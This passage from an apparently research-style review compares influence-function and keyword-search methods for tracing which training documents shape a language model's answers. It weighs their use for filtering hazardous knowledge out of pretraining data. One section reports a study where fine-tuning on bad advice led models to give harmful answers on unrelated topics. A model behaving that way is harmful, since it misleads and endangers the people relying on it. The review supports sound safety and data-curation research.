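Ruis and colleagues drew six random sequences from every batch of training data so that their sample would resemble the whole corpus. This gave 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, or about 2.5 billion tokens. They scored every document for every query, without a keyword filter, using EK-FAC on the multilayer perceptron layers.

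A document can raise the log-probability of a long reply more easily than that of a short one, so the researchers divided each score by the reply's information content, which is its negative log-probability, measured in nats. If a document raises the log-probability of two replies by 0.1, and one contains 2 nats and the other 20, the document's scores are 0.05 and 0.005. By this measure, individual documents usually influenced math replies less than factual ones.

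Each model also answered 20 control questions that looked like the others but required no recall or calculation. One control gives the height of a mountain on the invented planet Zog and then asks how tall the mountain is. Another reads, "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?"

### How often the answer appears

Ruis and colleagues searched the 500 top-ranked documents for each query, which is the top 0.01% of the sample. A larger model looked for the answer in each document, and the researchers checked its hits by hand. For math, they also counted an answer as present if its steps appeared in separate documents, for example 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another. In a companion post, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) explain that the resulting percentages refer to questions the model answered correctly:

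| Correctly answered questions | 7B | 35B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual, with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Math, with all the steps in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |

These percentages are based on few questions. With 20 correct factual replies per model, 55% is 11 questions and 30% is 6. The 7.4% is 2 math questions. Even for facts, the search often failed, perhaps because the relevant documents were in the unscored part of the corpus.

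The sample might also not have contained the steps needed for the math problems. To check this, Ruis and colleagues searched beyond the top 500 documents and found individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but all the steps for only one. One document containing 5 + 4 = 9 ranked 2,140th for a question that needed this sum. That rank is outside the top 500 but within the top 0.05% of the sample, so it is weak evidence that such documents don't matter.

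A document can also contain a needed step but rank high for another reason. The second-ranked document for (5 − 3) × 12 was a worksheet on the order of operations that happened to include 5 − 3. It ranked in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, most of which did not need that subtraction.

The form of the replies may explain part of the contrast. A factual reply is often one sentence built around the answer, while a worked solution is mostly phrases such as "calculate the difference in x-coordinates", with a few numbers in between. The influence score covers the whole reply, so a document that supplies only one of the numbers can affect only a small part of the reply. Even if the model retrieved its sums from memory, the top-ranked documents could still be mostly explanations of methods.

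### Procedural knowledge

Ruis and colleagues use "procedural knowledge" to mean information about how to reach a solution, whether a text describes the method or applies it. One high-ranking document for the slope questions is a short JavaScript function that computes (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1). For the line through (93, 28) and (74, 47), the function gives 19 / −19, or −1. It contains neither these points nor the answer, and it works for any line that isn't vertical.

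If such documents matter because of their method, a document that scores high for one slope question should score high for the others too. Ruis and colleagues tested this by correlating the scores of all 5 million documents for every pair of questions. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. For the 7B model, the average correlation was 0.32 between slope questions and 0.06 between factual questions. For the 35B model, the average between factual questions was 0.03.

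They then looked for pairs whose similarity was hard to explain by general features of the text. For each type of question, they took its highest correlation with any question of a different kind and counted the pairs within the type that exceeded it:

| Type of question | Model | Pairs above that level |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 7B | 120 of 190 |
| Slopes | 35B | 138 of 190 |
| Arithmetic | 7B | 84 of 190 |
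| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 |
| Facts | 7B | 5 of 780 |
| Facts | 35B | 0 of 780 |

Linear equations are the weak case. Their average correlation was only 0.16, and Ruis and colleagues attribute most of it to superficial similarities.

Surface form clearly contributed to the other correlations as well. The highest correlation between two factual questions was 0.63, between the chemical symbol for gold and the name for a housefly larva. The subjects are unrelated, but both replies are short sentences that end with the answer in quotation marks. Two slope solutions by the 7B model that use the same formula and reach the same answer had a correlation of 0.55, and the researchers suggest that it was not higher because one has fewer line breaks. The control question about a slope of −22 had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the real slope questions, so the word "slope" probably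 doesn't explain the result. Layout still might, because the control's reply isn't laid out like a worked solution.

Ruis and colleagues ran a small retraining test on fine-tuning, the further training that follows pretraining. They fine-tuned a 7B model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, some of which require counting or subtraction. When they removed the 2,000 most influential examples and fine-tuned again, accuracy was 38%, compared with 57% after removing 2,000 random ones. This shows that the scores can identify examples that matter for accuracy in a small dataset. They did not retrain a model on its pretraining data without the top-ranked documents, so the study doesn't establish whether removing web pages about slopes from a pretraining corpus would make a model worse at calculating slopes.

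### Does the larger model draw on more abstract documents?

The slope questions, which both models answered, offer the best comparison. Ruis and colleagues found 20 documents that give the method in code or equations. At least one of them was in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the 7B model, and for all 20 with the 35B model. Only 8 of these documents appeared in the 35B model's lists, compared with 18 in the 7B model's, but those 8 recurred more often. This is consistent with a larger model using a method more generally, though the result covers only one task.

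The two models' scores for the same prompt were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. Ruis and colleagues connect this to the Anthropic finding about abstraction, but noise could also produce a correlation this low. The 35B model's rankings did contain more documents that looked irrelevant, such as a timetable of a 1946 lunar eclipse that ranked first for one slope question.

For facts, if the evidence shows any trend as models grow, it is away from abstraction. Ruis and colleagues warn against comparing the 55% and 30% figures, so the fall is weak evidence that the larger model depends less on documents that state the answer. Only 16 of the 40 factual questions were the same for both models, and the 35B model's questions were more obscure. On the shared factual questions, the scores of the top 50,000 documents were on average 1.9 times as high for the 35B model. *Generalization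 v.s. Memorization* (2024) compared models' output probabilities with how often related phrases occur together in the training data. As models grew, memorization increased only for factual question answering, while output on translation and reasoning tasks became more novel.

The Cohere results therefore give some support for growing abstraction in one math task, but none for it in factual answers. Ruis and colleagues did not measure how lexical overlap changed with model size.

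### Later tests of the distinction

The finding about factual answers has been challenged more directly than the one about reasoning. Sindlinger and colleagues object that Ruis and colleagues did not isolate the property they were tracing, so a document could rank high because of some other feature it shares with the query. In Sindlinger and colleagues' controlled test, only 19% of the ten most influential sentences for each fact learned from Wikipedia mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. Another 66% mentioned just one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

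Background texts that do not state a fact may still help a model recall it. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) trained a 7B model on new material and found that adding surrounding knowledge improved learning about as much as adding paraphrases.

Training experiments support the idea that models can learn a procedure from examples and apply it to new cases. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replaced 0.09% of a billion-parameter model's training data with synthetic math problems, and the model learned to solve problems more complex than any in its training data. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026), a 150-million-parameter model did best on grade-school math when its training data was 20% worked solutions and 80% general web text about math.

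Ruis and colleagues left fine-tuning data out of their main analysis, although the replies came from fine-tuned versions of the models. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning data and found that difficult examples from both math and programming influenced math reasoning. Ruis and colleagues had likewise found that code was far more common among the top-ranked documents for math than in the corpus. But code was also overrepresented among the documents with the most negative scores and for the control questions that needed no reasoning, so a high rank alone does not show that code provides a useful method.

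### Facts and methods in a hazardous capability

A harmless laboratory problem shows how the two kinds of knowledge combine. A student dilutes a yeast culture tenfold three times, spreads 0.1 milliliters on a plate and later counts 42 colonies. The original culture contained about 42 / 0.1 × 1,000, or 420,000, live cells per milliliter. If the results for slopes carry over, a page that explains this calculation for bacteria in milk would rank high for this question, and probably for a similar question about a dangerous microbe.

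A page that explains dilution could contribute to a model's answer to a hazardous query. If a developer removed every text that explains dilution, the next model might fail at that query, but it would probably also fail at questions about food testing, brewing and medicine. Abstract relevance to a hazardous query is therefore not enough to justify removing a text.

General texts can matter a great deal. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) trained small models with one data source left out at a time. Leaving out a collection of general educational web pages damaged knowledge, math and code more than leaving out any other source, while Wikipedia contributed mainly factual knowledge. In *Procedural Pretraining*, training a model first on sequences of balanced brackets raised its accuracy at finding a detail in a long text from 10% to 98%. The brackets have no subject matter, so a model's later use of this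 skill on a virology paper would not be a reason to call them hazardous.

If a dangerous task requires both a rare fact and a common method, removing either could block it, and removing the fact would do less damage to the model's other abilities. Removing the fact works only if the developer finds enough of the texts that support it and users can't supply it. Removing a method can also fail if users supply it. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) improved models' results in math, science and coding by giving them relevant procedures from a database while they worked on a problem.

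But methods can be harmful. A protocol for one dangerous organism is procedural knowledge that may have few other uses. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) says that work based on WMDP aims to remove dangerous "factual or procedural knowledge". Some removal methods suit only factual knowledge. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) represents knowledge as single facts linking two things, and acknowledges that this format may not easily capture procedures.

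A developer therefore needs to know how specific a text's contribution is, whether the text is factual or procedural. The developer can score the text for harmless questions that use the same method. The page on dilution should rank high for many of these questions, while the dangerous protocol should rank high for few. Retraining the model without the text is a stronger test. When Dai and colleagues removed the indirect evidence for one point of grammar, accuracy on that point fell by a median of 11.4 percentage points, while removing the evidence for a different point lowered it by only 0.3. A similar pattern for hazardous and ordinary biology would show that the developer could remove the flagged texts with little loss of ordinary biology knowledge.

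Three simple kinds of math are a narrow basis for predictions about biology. Ruis and colleagues found no evidence that documents about one of their tasks helped with another, so a laboratory method may also be less general than it seems. Their math queries also included every step of the solution, whereas the reply to a WMDP question can be a single letter. Even if the model needs a method to choose that letter, the reply contains no written steps that a methods text could make more probable.

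## Keyword search compared with influence scores for tracing facts

Keyword search can find documents that state a fact with little compute. Influence scores take far more, so they are useful for this task only if they find documents that keyword search misses. Chang and colleagues (ICLR 2025) compared the two methods across a model's whole pretraining corpus. BM25, a keyword search method, was better at finding passages that state a fact, while influence scores were better at finding passages that make the model more likely to give the answer. The passage with the highest influence score for a dangerous fact may therefore not be one that states it.

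### How TrackStar scores a passage

Chang and colleagues trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on two passes through the English part of C4, a public collection of web text. This part has about 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they used their method, TrackStar, to score every passage, without a keyword filter or random sampling. Researchers have since used TrackStar on science benchmarks and biosecurity texts.

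TrackStar starts from the usual query and document gradients, taken over all the model's parameters except the word-embedding table. It then changes each gradient in four steps:

1. **Optimizer correction.** During training, the optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters) keeps an estimate of the squared size of each parameter's gradient. TrackStar divides each entry by the square root of this estimate, so that parameters with large gradients everywhere, like the comma parameter in the earlier example, do not dominate.
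2. **Compression.** Nobody can store 8 billion numbers for each of 365 million passages. TrackStar multiplies each gradient by random matrices that reduce it to 65,536 numbers while roughly preserving dot products. The results still fill 87 terabytes, but they can be reused for any later query.
3. **Curvature correction.** The optimizer correction treats each parameter separately. A second correction accounts for how the compressed entries vary together. This is the matrix into which Chang and colleagues mix query gradients, in a proportion that shrinks roughly the 1,000 strongest directions the queries share.
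4. **Normalization.** TrackStar rescales each gradient to a length of 1, so the final dot product measures only how closely the two gradients point in the same direction.

Normalization matters most for long texts. Suppose the query gradient is (0, 1), a long web page has the gradient (30, 10) and a short passage has (0, 2). The plain dot products are 10 and 2, so the web page ranks first. After normalization the scores are 0.32 and 1, so the short passage ranks first.

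### Two tests of a retrieved passage

The queries were a sample of 5,415 facts, both rare and common, written in a fixed form, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA". Chang and colleagues asked two questions about each method's top-ranked passages.

The first is whether the passage states the fact. For C4, a separate language model made this judgment. The researchers checked 100 passages of each kind by hand and found that the model was wrong about 13% of those it marked as stating the fact and 11% of those it marked as not stating it. They report how often a passage that states the fact appears in the top ten. They also report the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average score across queries. A query scores 1 if the highest-ranked passage that states the fact is first, 0.5 if it is second and 0.25 if it is fourth.

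The second measure is whether one more training step on a passage raises the probability of the answer. The researchers averaged the change over the top ten passages for each fact.

Both tests used C4 and a smaller collection of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, where existing labels show which sentences state each fact. The comparison also included Gecko, a model that represents texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.

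| Collection | Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Fact stated in top ten | Rise in answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | BM25 | 0.592 | 77.3% | 0.41 |
| Wikipedia | Gecko | 0.620 | 79.4% | 0.31 |
| Wikipedia | TrackStar | 0.365 | 49.6% | 0.90 |
| Wikipedia | Sentences labeled as stating the fact | – | – | 0.52 |
| C4 | BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| C4 | Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
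| C4 | TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |

On C4, TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability about 2.5 times as much as BM25's. Even sentences labeled as stating the fact had less effect than TrackStar's passages, so BM25's lower result is not simply due to retrieving the wrong passages. Gecko searches by meaning and had results similar to BM25's, so the difference is not only between matching words and matching meaning.

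Each test favors one method. The labels for the Wikipedia sentences relied partly on matching names, which Chang and colleagues acknowledge favors word matching. The further training step favors TrackStar because an influence score estimates nearly the same quantity that the step measures.

The further training step also undervalues passages about facts the model already knows. The labeled sentences raised the answer's probability by 1.10 points for facts the model got wrong, but only 0.32 points for facts it got right. The passages TrackStar selected had a larger effect than the labeled sentences in both groups, so this bias doesn't explain all of TrackStar's lead.

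### Influential passages that do not state the fact

One query is about where Alemayehu Shumye died, and the 8-billion-parameter model correctly answered Addis Ababa. TrackStar's top passage is a biography of a different man, Alemayehu G. Mariam, a political scientist in California who writes about Ethiopia. The second is a reader's comment on a song, under the title "Addis Ababa Bete Alemayehu Eshete". Neither passage mentions Shumye or his death, but both could make "Addis Ababa" more probable after the name "Alemayehu", and TrackStar's scores predict that they do. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model hasn't learned about the person, and its answer is a guess based on the association between names and nationalities.

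A correct answer to a hazardous question could also be a guess of this kind. The passages that influenced it would then be ordinary texts that make that answer seem likely, and none would need to contain the dangerous fact.

Other passages support the answer indirectly. For a query about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage says that he was born in Amsterdam, so a reader could guess that he spoke Dutch. Sometimes one passage passes both tests. For a query about the birthplace of the painter Jacques-Louis David, Chang and colleagues show a top passage that says he was born in Paris.

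The paper also shows the top passage for ten randomly sampled queries. All ten passages repeat some of the query's wording or a close variant of a name in it, but only one, about the cast of the television series *Happily Divorced*, clearly states the fact in the query. For the query that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top passage says that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. For a query about a man called Jean-Baptiste Forest, the top passage is about a different Jean-Baptiste, who turned a film into animated images. So even in a model with 8 billion parameters, the top-ranked documents for facts often share words with the query, and often those words have nothing to do with the fact.

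Across all queries, 62% of TrackStar's top ten passages contained at least part of the answer's name. The share that stated the fact depended on how common the fact was. For facts whose two names appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages, it was close to 40%. It was lower for the most common facts, perhaps because the model learned them early and their gradients had shrunk by the end of training. Some results were noise, such as a gaming podcast that ranked first for a query about the city where Cadillac was founded.

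### What changes with model size and training

TrackStar's top passages were more likely to state the fact when the model was larger or had trained on more tokens. Chang and colleagues conclude that better models rely more on passages that contain the facts they recall. The two tests still gave different results for the largest model, as the table shows.

This may be compatible with the Anthropic finding that larger models rely less on shared words, though the two seem to conflict. A passage that states a fact usually names both things the fact connects, so it shares words with the query. If more such passages rank near the top for larger models, lexical overlap for factual queries could stay the same or even increase. But a small model's top passages may share only a first name or a stock phrase with the query, whereas a larger model's share words because they are about the same fact. Chang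 and colleagues did not report overlap by model size, so they can't confirm this.

The trend is also the opposite of the Cohere results, in which the larger model's top-ranked documents contained the answer to a factual question less often than the smaller model's. Chang and colleagues provide the better comparison, because they used the same facts for every model and trained all three on the same data in the same order. But the trend may also arise because a better model has less noisy gradients, which would improve TrackStar's rankings even if the model relied on these passages no more than a weaker model does.

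### Results that favor keyword search

TrackStar's advantage on the further-training-step test did not carry over to a much smaller model. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained a GPT-2-style model on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They had it write 25 sentences, took one training step on the top passages for each, and measured how much the sentence's probability changed:

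| Passages used | BM25 | TrackStar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 159.1% | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Top 10 | 57.0% | 8.9% | 8.8% |

These percentages are relative to the sentence's original probability and count falls as well as rises, so they can't be compared directly with Chang and colleagues' percentage points. For a sentence about ancient Rome, BM25's top passage described Roman culture, and TrackStar's was a list of rulers in the British Isles. Berdoz and colleagues left out the part of the curvature correction that uses query gradients. They also traced whole sentences, and the common phrases in those sentences may favor passages with the same words. If TrackStar improves as models improve, a model this small puts it at a disadvantage.

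Keyword search also did better in a test with invented facts, where Yu and colleagues report an average of 0.96 for BM25 and 0.03 for TrackStar.

Training a model one step further on a set of passages doesn't show what it would lose if it were retrained without them. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports results for a method that compares only the internal representations of texts. The method's linear datamodeling score on a small model was 0.01, so it predicted almost nothing about the effects of retraining. Yet on a 7-billion-parameter model, one further training step on the texts it ranked highest raised the answer's probability slightly.

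Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, tested keyword search by retraining. They used the OLMo 2 models, whose developers published the training data and copies of the models saved during training. They chose multiple-choice questions that a model had just learned to answer, and went back to an earlier copy. For each question, they replaced the 1,000 documents with the highest BM25 scores in the next stretch of training data with unrelated ones, then repeated the training. They did the same with documents chosen by an embedding method, which compares texts by meaning, as Gecko does. Guessing would give about 25% to 28% accuracy.

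| Benchmark | Model | Original data | BM25 matches replaced | Embedding matches replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science exams) | 1B | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| SciQ (science exams) | 7B | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 1B | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 7B | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 1B | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
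| MMLU (57 subjects) | 7B | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |

Documents that share words with a science question can therefore matter a great deal to the model's ability to answer it. But accuracy stayed well above guessing after they were replaced, so that ability did not come only from them. For SciQ, the researchers replaced between 10% and 21% of the documents and did not compare this with replacing other science texts, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from having less science in the data. They also covered only a short, early stretch of training and did not test a gradient method.

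In another experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues used simple facts that connect two names. Replacing documents that contained both names lowered accuracy on those facts and barely affected other facts. Replacing every document that contained either name stopped the model from learning the facts at all, but this required replacing 17% to 44% of the data. Documents that mention only half of a fact may therefore help a model learn it, which makes TrackStar's partial matches, such as the passages about other people named Alemayehu, harder to dismiss as errors.

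### Do the methods retrieve the same documents?

Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 attribution methods based on gradients, a model's internal states, text embeddings or shared words in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. They fine-tuned seven models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters on five datasets and scored 1,000 documents from each. Methods of the same type tended to agree in at least some respects, but agreement between types was much weaker, and the rankings from gradients and embeddings were almost uncorrelated.

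They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. When the two methods were of different types, accuracy exceeded 65% only for shared words and embeddings. Even this measure may overstate agreement, because the predictor can also be right by learning that a high score from one method goes with a low score from the other.

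The researchers also compared the five documents that each method rated most similar to a given document. For each dataset, they picked the case in which two methods' selections overlapped most. Even in these cases, BM25 and plain gradients shared only one of the five documents in four datasets and two in the fifth dataset. BM25 and an embedding model shared two to four. In the code dataset, the documents selected using gradients often had the same layout as the original but did not help solve its problem. BM25 often matched documents on instructions that recur throughout a dataset.

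These results come from fine-tuning data and an indirect BM25 method, which treated two documents as similar if they had similar BM25 scores against the rest of the dataset. The overlap could differ for an ordinary keyword search of a pretraining corpus.

Schoenegger and Roth call the correlation between two methods' scores "functional alignment", but they did not test whether the documents each method selects have similar effects on a model. The other experiments suggest that the effects differ. The documents TrackStar selected had more effect on Chang and colleagues' large model, while those BM25 selected had more effect on Berdoz and colleagues' small one.

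### What an auditor can learn from both methods

If both methods rank a passage high and it states the answer, as document A does for the yeast question, it is a strong candidate for a cause. But the two methods are not independent, because shared words can raise an influence score too. The comment about the Ethiopian song contains both "Alemayehu" and "Addis Ababa", so a keyword search might also rank it high. An auditor has to read the passage to tell whether it states the answer or only shares words with the query.

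A passage that ranks high only in keyword search may be irrelevant, like bread recipe B. But if it states the answer, a low influence score is a poor reason to leave it in the corpus. The score may be low because the model has already learned the fact so well that the gradient is small, or because the passage gives the answer before the subject of the question.

The influence score is worth computing for the passages that it ranks high and keyword search does not. These passages might explain a related idea, like document C, or make the model more likely to guess the answer. They might also share only the question's layout, like document D, or be noise. Reading the passages can rule out some of these explanations, but only a retraining test with a matched control can show whether the model needed them.

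A developer who wants to remove every statement of a dangerous fact should start with keyword search, which finds more of them than influence scores do. Nadkarni and colleagues' results suggest that removing those statements would weaken the model's ability without necessarily eliminating it. Removing every text that mentions either half of the fact might work better, but if the fact is which receptor a virus binds to, that would also remove much of the ordinary research on the virus and the receptor.

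## Whether a small model can stand in for a large one

Influence rankings take more compute to produce for larger models. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry estimate in *Small-to-Large Generalization* that scoring 80 million text sequences takes about 64 times as much compute with an 8-billion-parameter model as with a 125-million-parameter one. An auditor could avoid most of that computation by ranking the documents with a small model, called a proxy model, and using the ranking for the large one.

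The Anthropic study gives a reason to doubt that a small model can stand in for a large one. Its smallest model's top-ranked documents often shared only words with the query, while its largest model's more often shared a theme. For the yeast question, the top document might be B, the bread recipe, for a proxy model and C, the explanation of how other organisms survive drying, for a large model. A developer who relied on the proxy model would then delete recipes and leave the explanation in the corpus.

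### Training on different sources

Khaddaj and colleagues first asked, more broadly, whether a change in the training data affects small and large models in the same way. Their large model had 760 million parameters, and their smallest proxy model had 40 million. They trained each model separately on ten training sets. Six were existing collections, including Wikipedia, books, scientific articles and a general mix of web text. Selection algorithms picked the documents for the other four, and for one of these they picked the documents expected to harm performance most.

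They then measured each copy's loss, the negative log-probability of the correct text, on six test sets. C4 and the Pile are collections of general text. The task in LAMBADA is to predict the last word of a passage, and the task in HellaSwag is to choose the most sensible ending from several options. SQuAD contains questions about a supplied passage, and TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions.

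For each test set, the researchers correlated the proxy model's losses with the large model's across the training sets. Suppose a proxy model has losses of 4.0, 4.4 and 5.0 after training on web text, books and code, and the large model has losses of 3.0, 3.2 and 3.5. The correlation is 1 even though the large model's losses are all lower, because its loss always changes by half as much as the proxy's from one training set to another.

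The losses of 57-million-parameter models generally correlated strongly with those of the large model, although the small models used 175 times less training compute. An appendix gives different figures for the small model in the same comparison: 80 million parameters and 85 times less compute. Agreement generally weakened as the proxy models got smaller. The losses of the 40-million-parameter models, which used 370 times less compute than the large model, still correlated highly with its losses on four test sets, but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA.

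Those two exceptions matter to an auditor because a hazardous query is also a question, and TriviaQA, like WMDP, tests what a model knows. But WMDP is multiple-choice, like HellaSwag, where proxy models worked well even when their accuracy was no better than guessing. This is possible because loss can change when accuracy does not. If better data raises the probability of the correct option from 0.15 to 0.20 while a wrong option stays at 0.40, the loss falls but the model still picks the wrong option. A proxy model that cannot answer a hazardous question may therefore still show which sources help with it.

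An auditor usually wants to trace one question at a time, and the two models agreed less consistently on single questions. Their losses correlated well on the great majority of individual HellaSwag questions, but less well on individual SQuAD questions.

The changes in training data were also very large. Replacing books with code alters almost everything a model learns, so it is not surprising that small and large models responded in related ways. Removing a few thousand virology papers from a web corpus is a much smaller change, and these correlations do not show whether small and large models would also respond similarly to that.

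### Attribution scores from small image classifiers

Khaddaj and colleagues tested whether a small model's attribution scores predict a large model's behavior, but they used image classifiers. They computed scores for networks of different widths with TRAK, Park and colleagues' gradient-based method. They then used the linear datamodeling score to measure how well each network's scores predicted the largest network's outputs when it was trained on random subsets of the images.

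On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs, the largest network's scores reached a correlation of about 0.21, and scores from networks up to 1,000 times smaller reached at least 0.19. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the correlation fell sharply only for networks more than 1,000 times smaller. The small networks nearly matched the largest one on ImageNet, but even its correlation was weak. Khaddaj and colleagues blame this weakness on both the attribution methods and the randomness of training, and they warn that better methods might depend on model size in a different way.

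A separate experiment comes closer to what a developer would do. For each of four CIFAR-10 test images, the researchers removed various groups of training images, such as some of those with the highest influence or those most similar to the test image. They then retrained a small network and one with about 64 times as many parameters, eight times each on every version of the data. The two networks' preference for the correct label rose and fell together, and the relationship was nearly linear.

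This is good evidence that targeted removals can affect both small and large networks. But image classifiers do not process text, so neither experiment can show whether a small language model's ranking depends too much on shared words.

### Choosing data for a larger language model

Khaddaj and colleagues tested how useful a proxy model's scores are for choosing a language model's training data. They scored 80 million sequences, or 160 billion tokens, with models of 125 million, 350 million and 760 million parameters. Each sequence's score was its estimated average effect on many examples from SQuAD or LAMBADA. They then trained a new 760-million-parameter model on the best-scoring sequences, about 9% of the total.

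The new model did much better than one trained on a random selection of the same size, whichever model supplied the scores. The benefit began to shrink once the proxy model's training compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's.

A proxy model can succeed at this task without finding the large model's top-ranked documents. The selection contained about 7.5 million sequences, so two rankings could produce equally useful selections with entirely different top tens. Averaging over many questions also removes much of what is specific to each one, but an auditor tracing a single hazardous query has only that query and can't average.

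The paper also shows random samples of the sequences rated most helpful for SQuAD for each model. At every size, some are in question-and-answer form, such as a quiz on Australian plants and animals for the 350-million-parameter model and a city's answers to residents' questions for the largest. Others have no obvious connection to the task, such as notes on the numbering of Canon printers. The samples show no clear shift from shared words to shared ideas as model size increases, but the query is averaged over many unrelated passages, so it has little distinctive wording for a document to share.

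### Why both findings can be true

Khaddaj and colleagues mostly measured the effects of whole training sets, while Grosse and colleagues inspected individual top-ranked documents. Small and large models can give the same ranking of sources but different rankings of the documents within them. Suppose one source contains the recipe B and the explanation C, and another contains only the exam sheet D. In a small model, B contributes 3 units to the yeast answer and C contributes 1. In a large model, B contributes 1 and C contributes 3. D contributes 1 in both. Removing the source with B and C subtracts 4 units in each model, and removing the one with D subtracts 1. A comparison of sources would find perfect agreement, even though the top-ranked document is B in the small model and C in the large one.

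The two studies also cover different model sizes. The largest language model in *Small-to-Large Generalization* has 760 million parameters, slightly fewer than the smallest in the Anthropic study. If the shift toward shared ideas happens mainly above that size, Khaddaj and colleagues could not have seen it.

In the Cohere study, the two models' scores for individual documents were almost unrelated, which is a bad sign for proxy models. To tell whether noise explains this, one would need to compare the scores from two training runs of the same model.

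### An experiment that would connect them

Researchers could test this directly by training a small and a large language model on the same corpus and ranking the documents with each, using questions that both models answer correctly. They would then retrain the large model in separate runs, leaving out the small model's top-ranked documents, the large model's own, or a matched control set. If removing the small model's choices hurt the large model's answers as much as removing its own, the small model would be a good enough proxy, even if the two lists had few documents in common. BM25 scores would show whether the small model's list shared more words with the questions than the large model's list did. If so, and if removing the small model's list did less damage, the worry about word matching would be justified.

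Researchers have done parts of this experiment. Dai and colleagues retrained their 67-million-parameter models without the top-ranked sentences, but they did not train a larger model on the same reduced corpus. *STRIDE* (2026) used 256 subsets of pretraining data at each of four model sizes, from 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, to measure how well attribution scores predict the effects of training. Researchers could use such measurements to test the smallest model's scores against the largest model's outputs, but they would first have to match the training data, because the largest model trained on nearly seven times as many tokens as the smallest.

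### Moving a ranking between models in fine-tuning

Two groups have ranked fine-tuning examples with one model and used the ranking to retrain a model of a different size. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) studies how models fine-tuned on bad advice start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. After training on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model gave harmful answers about 45% of the time. Removing the highest-influence fifth of the examples lowered this to about 40%, and removing the lowest-influence fifth raised it to almost 55%.

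The researchers then used scores from other models to choose which examples to remove. These scores often worked, but usually less well than OLMo's own. Scores from models closer in size were not reliably better. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, scores from the 14-billion-parameter model had only half the effect on the 7-billion-parameter model that the smaller model's own scores had.

Paulo and colleagues also compared scores from different training runs of the same model, a baseline that the Cohere comparison lacks. The rank correlations were 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 for automotive advice, and some were negative for career and educational advice. Much of the disagreement between models therefore comes from something other than randomness in training, at least for this behavior.

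In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for fine-tuning examples that affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They compared the 1,600 top-ranked examples out of 64,000 for two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The two lists shared 41.5% of their examples, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. Rewriting the answers in examples chosen using the smaller model generally affected larger models much more than rewriting random examples did.

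But deleting top-ranked examples did not reliably have the predicted effect, even when they were chosen using the model's own scores. A ranking can therefore carry over from one model to another and still be a poor guide to what a developer should delete. Luo and colleagues may have reached a different result from Paulo and colleagues because they normally deleted 2.5% of the data rather than 20%.

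### Does the proxy model's ranking depend more on words?

Neither fine-tuning study measured whether the smaller models favored shared words. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) compared influence rankings with BM25 for 100 queries and 100,000 documents. For a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents, compared with the 0.1% expected by chance. The paper reports similar results for six models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. Only two of the six, the small and medium versions of GPT-2, have the same developer and training data, so the comparison reveals little about the effect of size.

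Sindlinger and colleagues ran controlled experiments that offer some support for the worry. They increased the training data from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens and used a larger model for the biggest amounts. For sentences such as "The boy hurt himself", training sentences with the same construction ranked near the top more often when the model had less training. With more training, related sentences such as "the boy hurt his knee" took up more of the list. The change was modest for the other three grammatical constructions. A proxy model's ranking might therefore miss indirect support for some abilities but not others.

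*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) reports more favorable results. It found that proxy models with an architecture similar to the target's remain effective when their size differs. It also found meaningful patterns in scores from language models with random parameters. Such models have learned no scientific ideas, so some of the signal that carries over between models may come from wording and layout.

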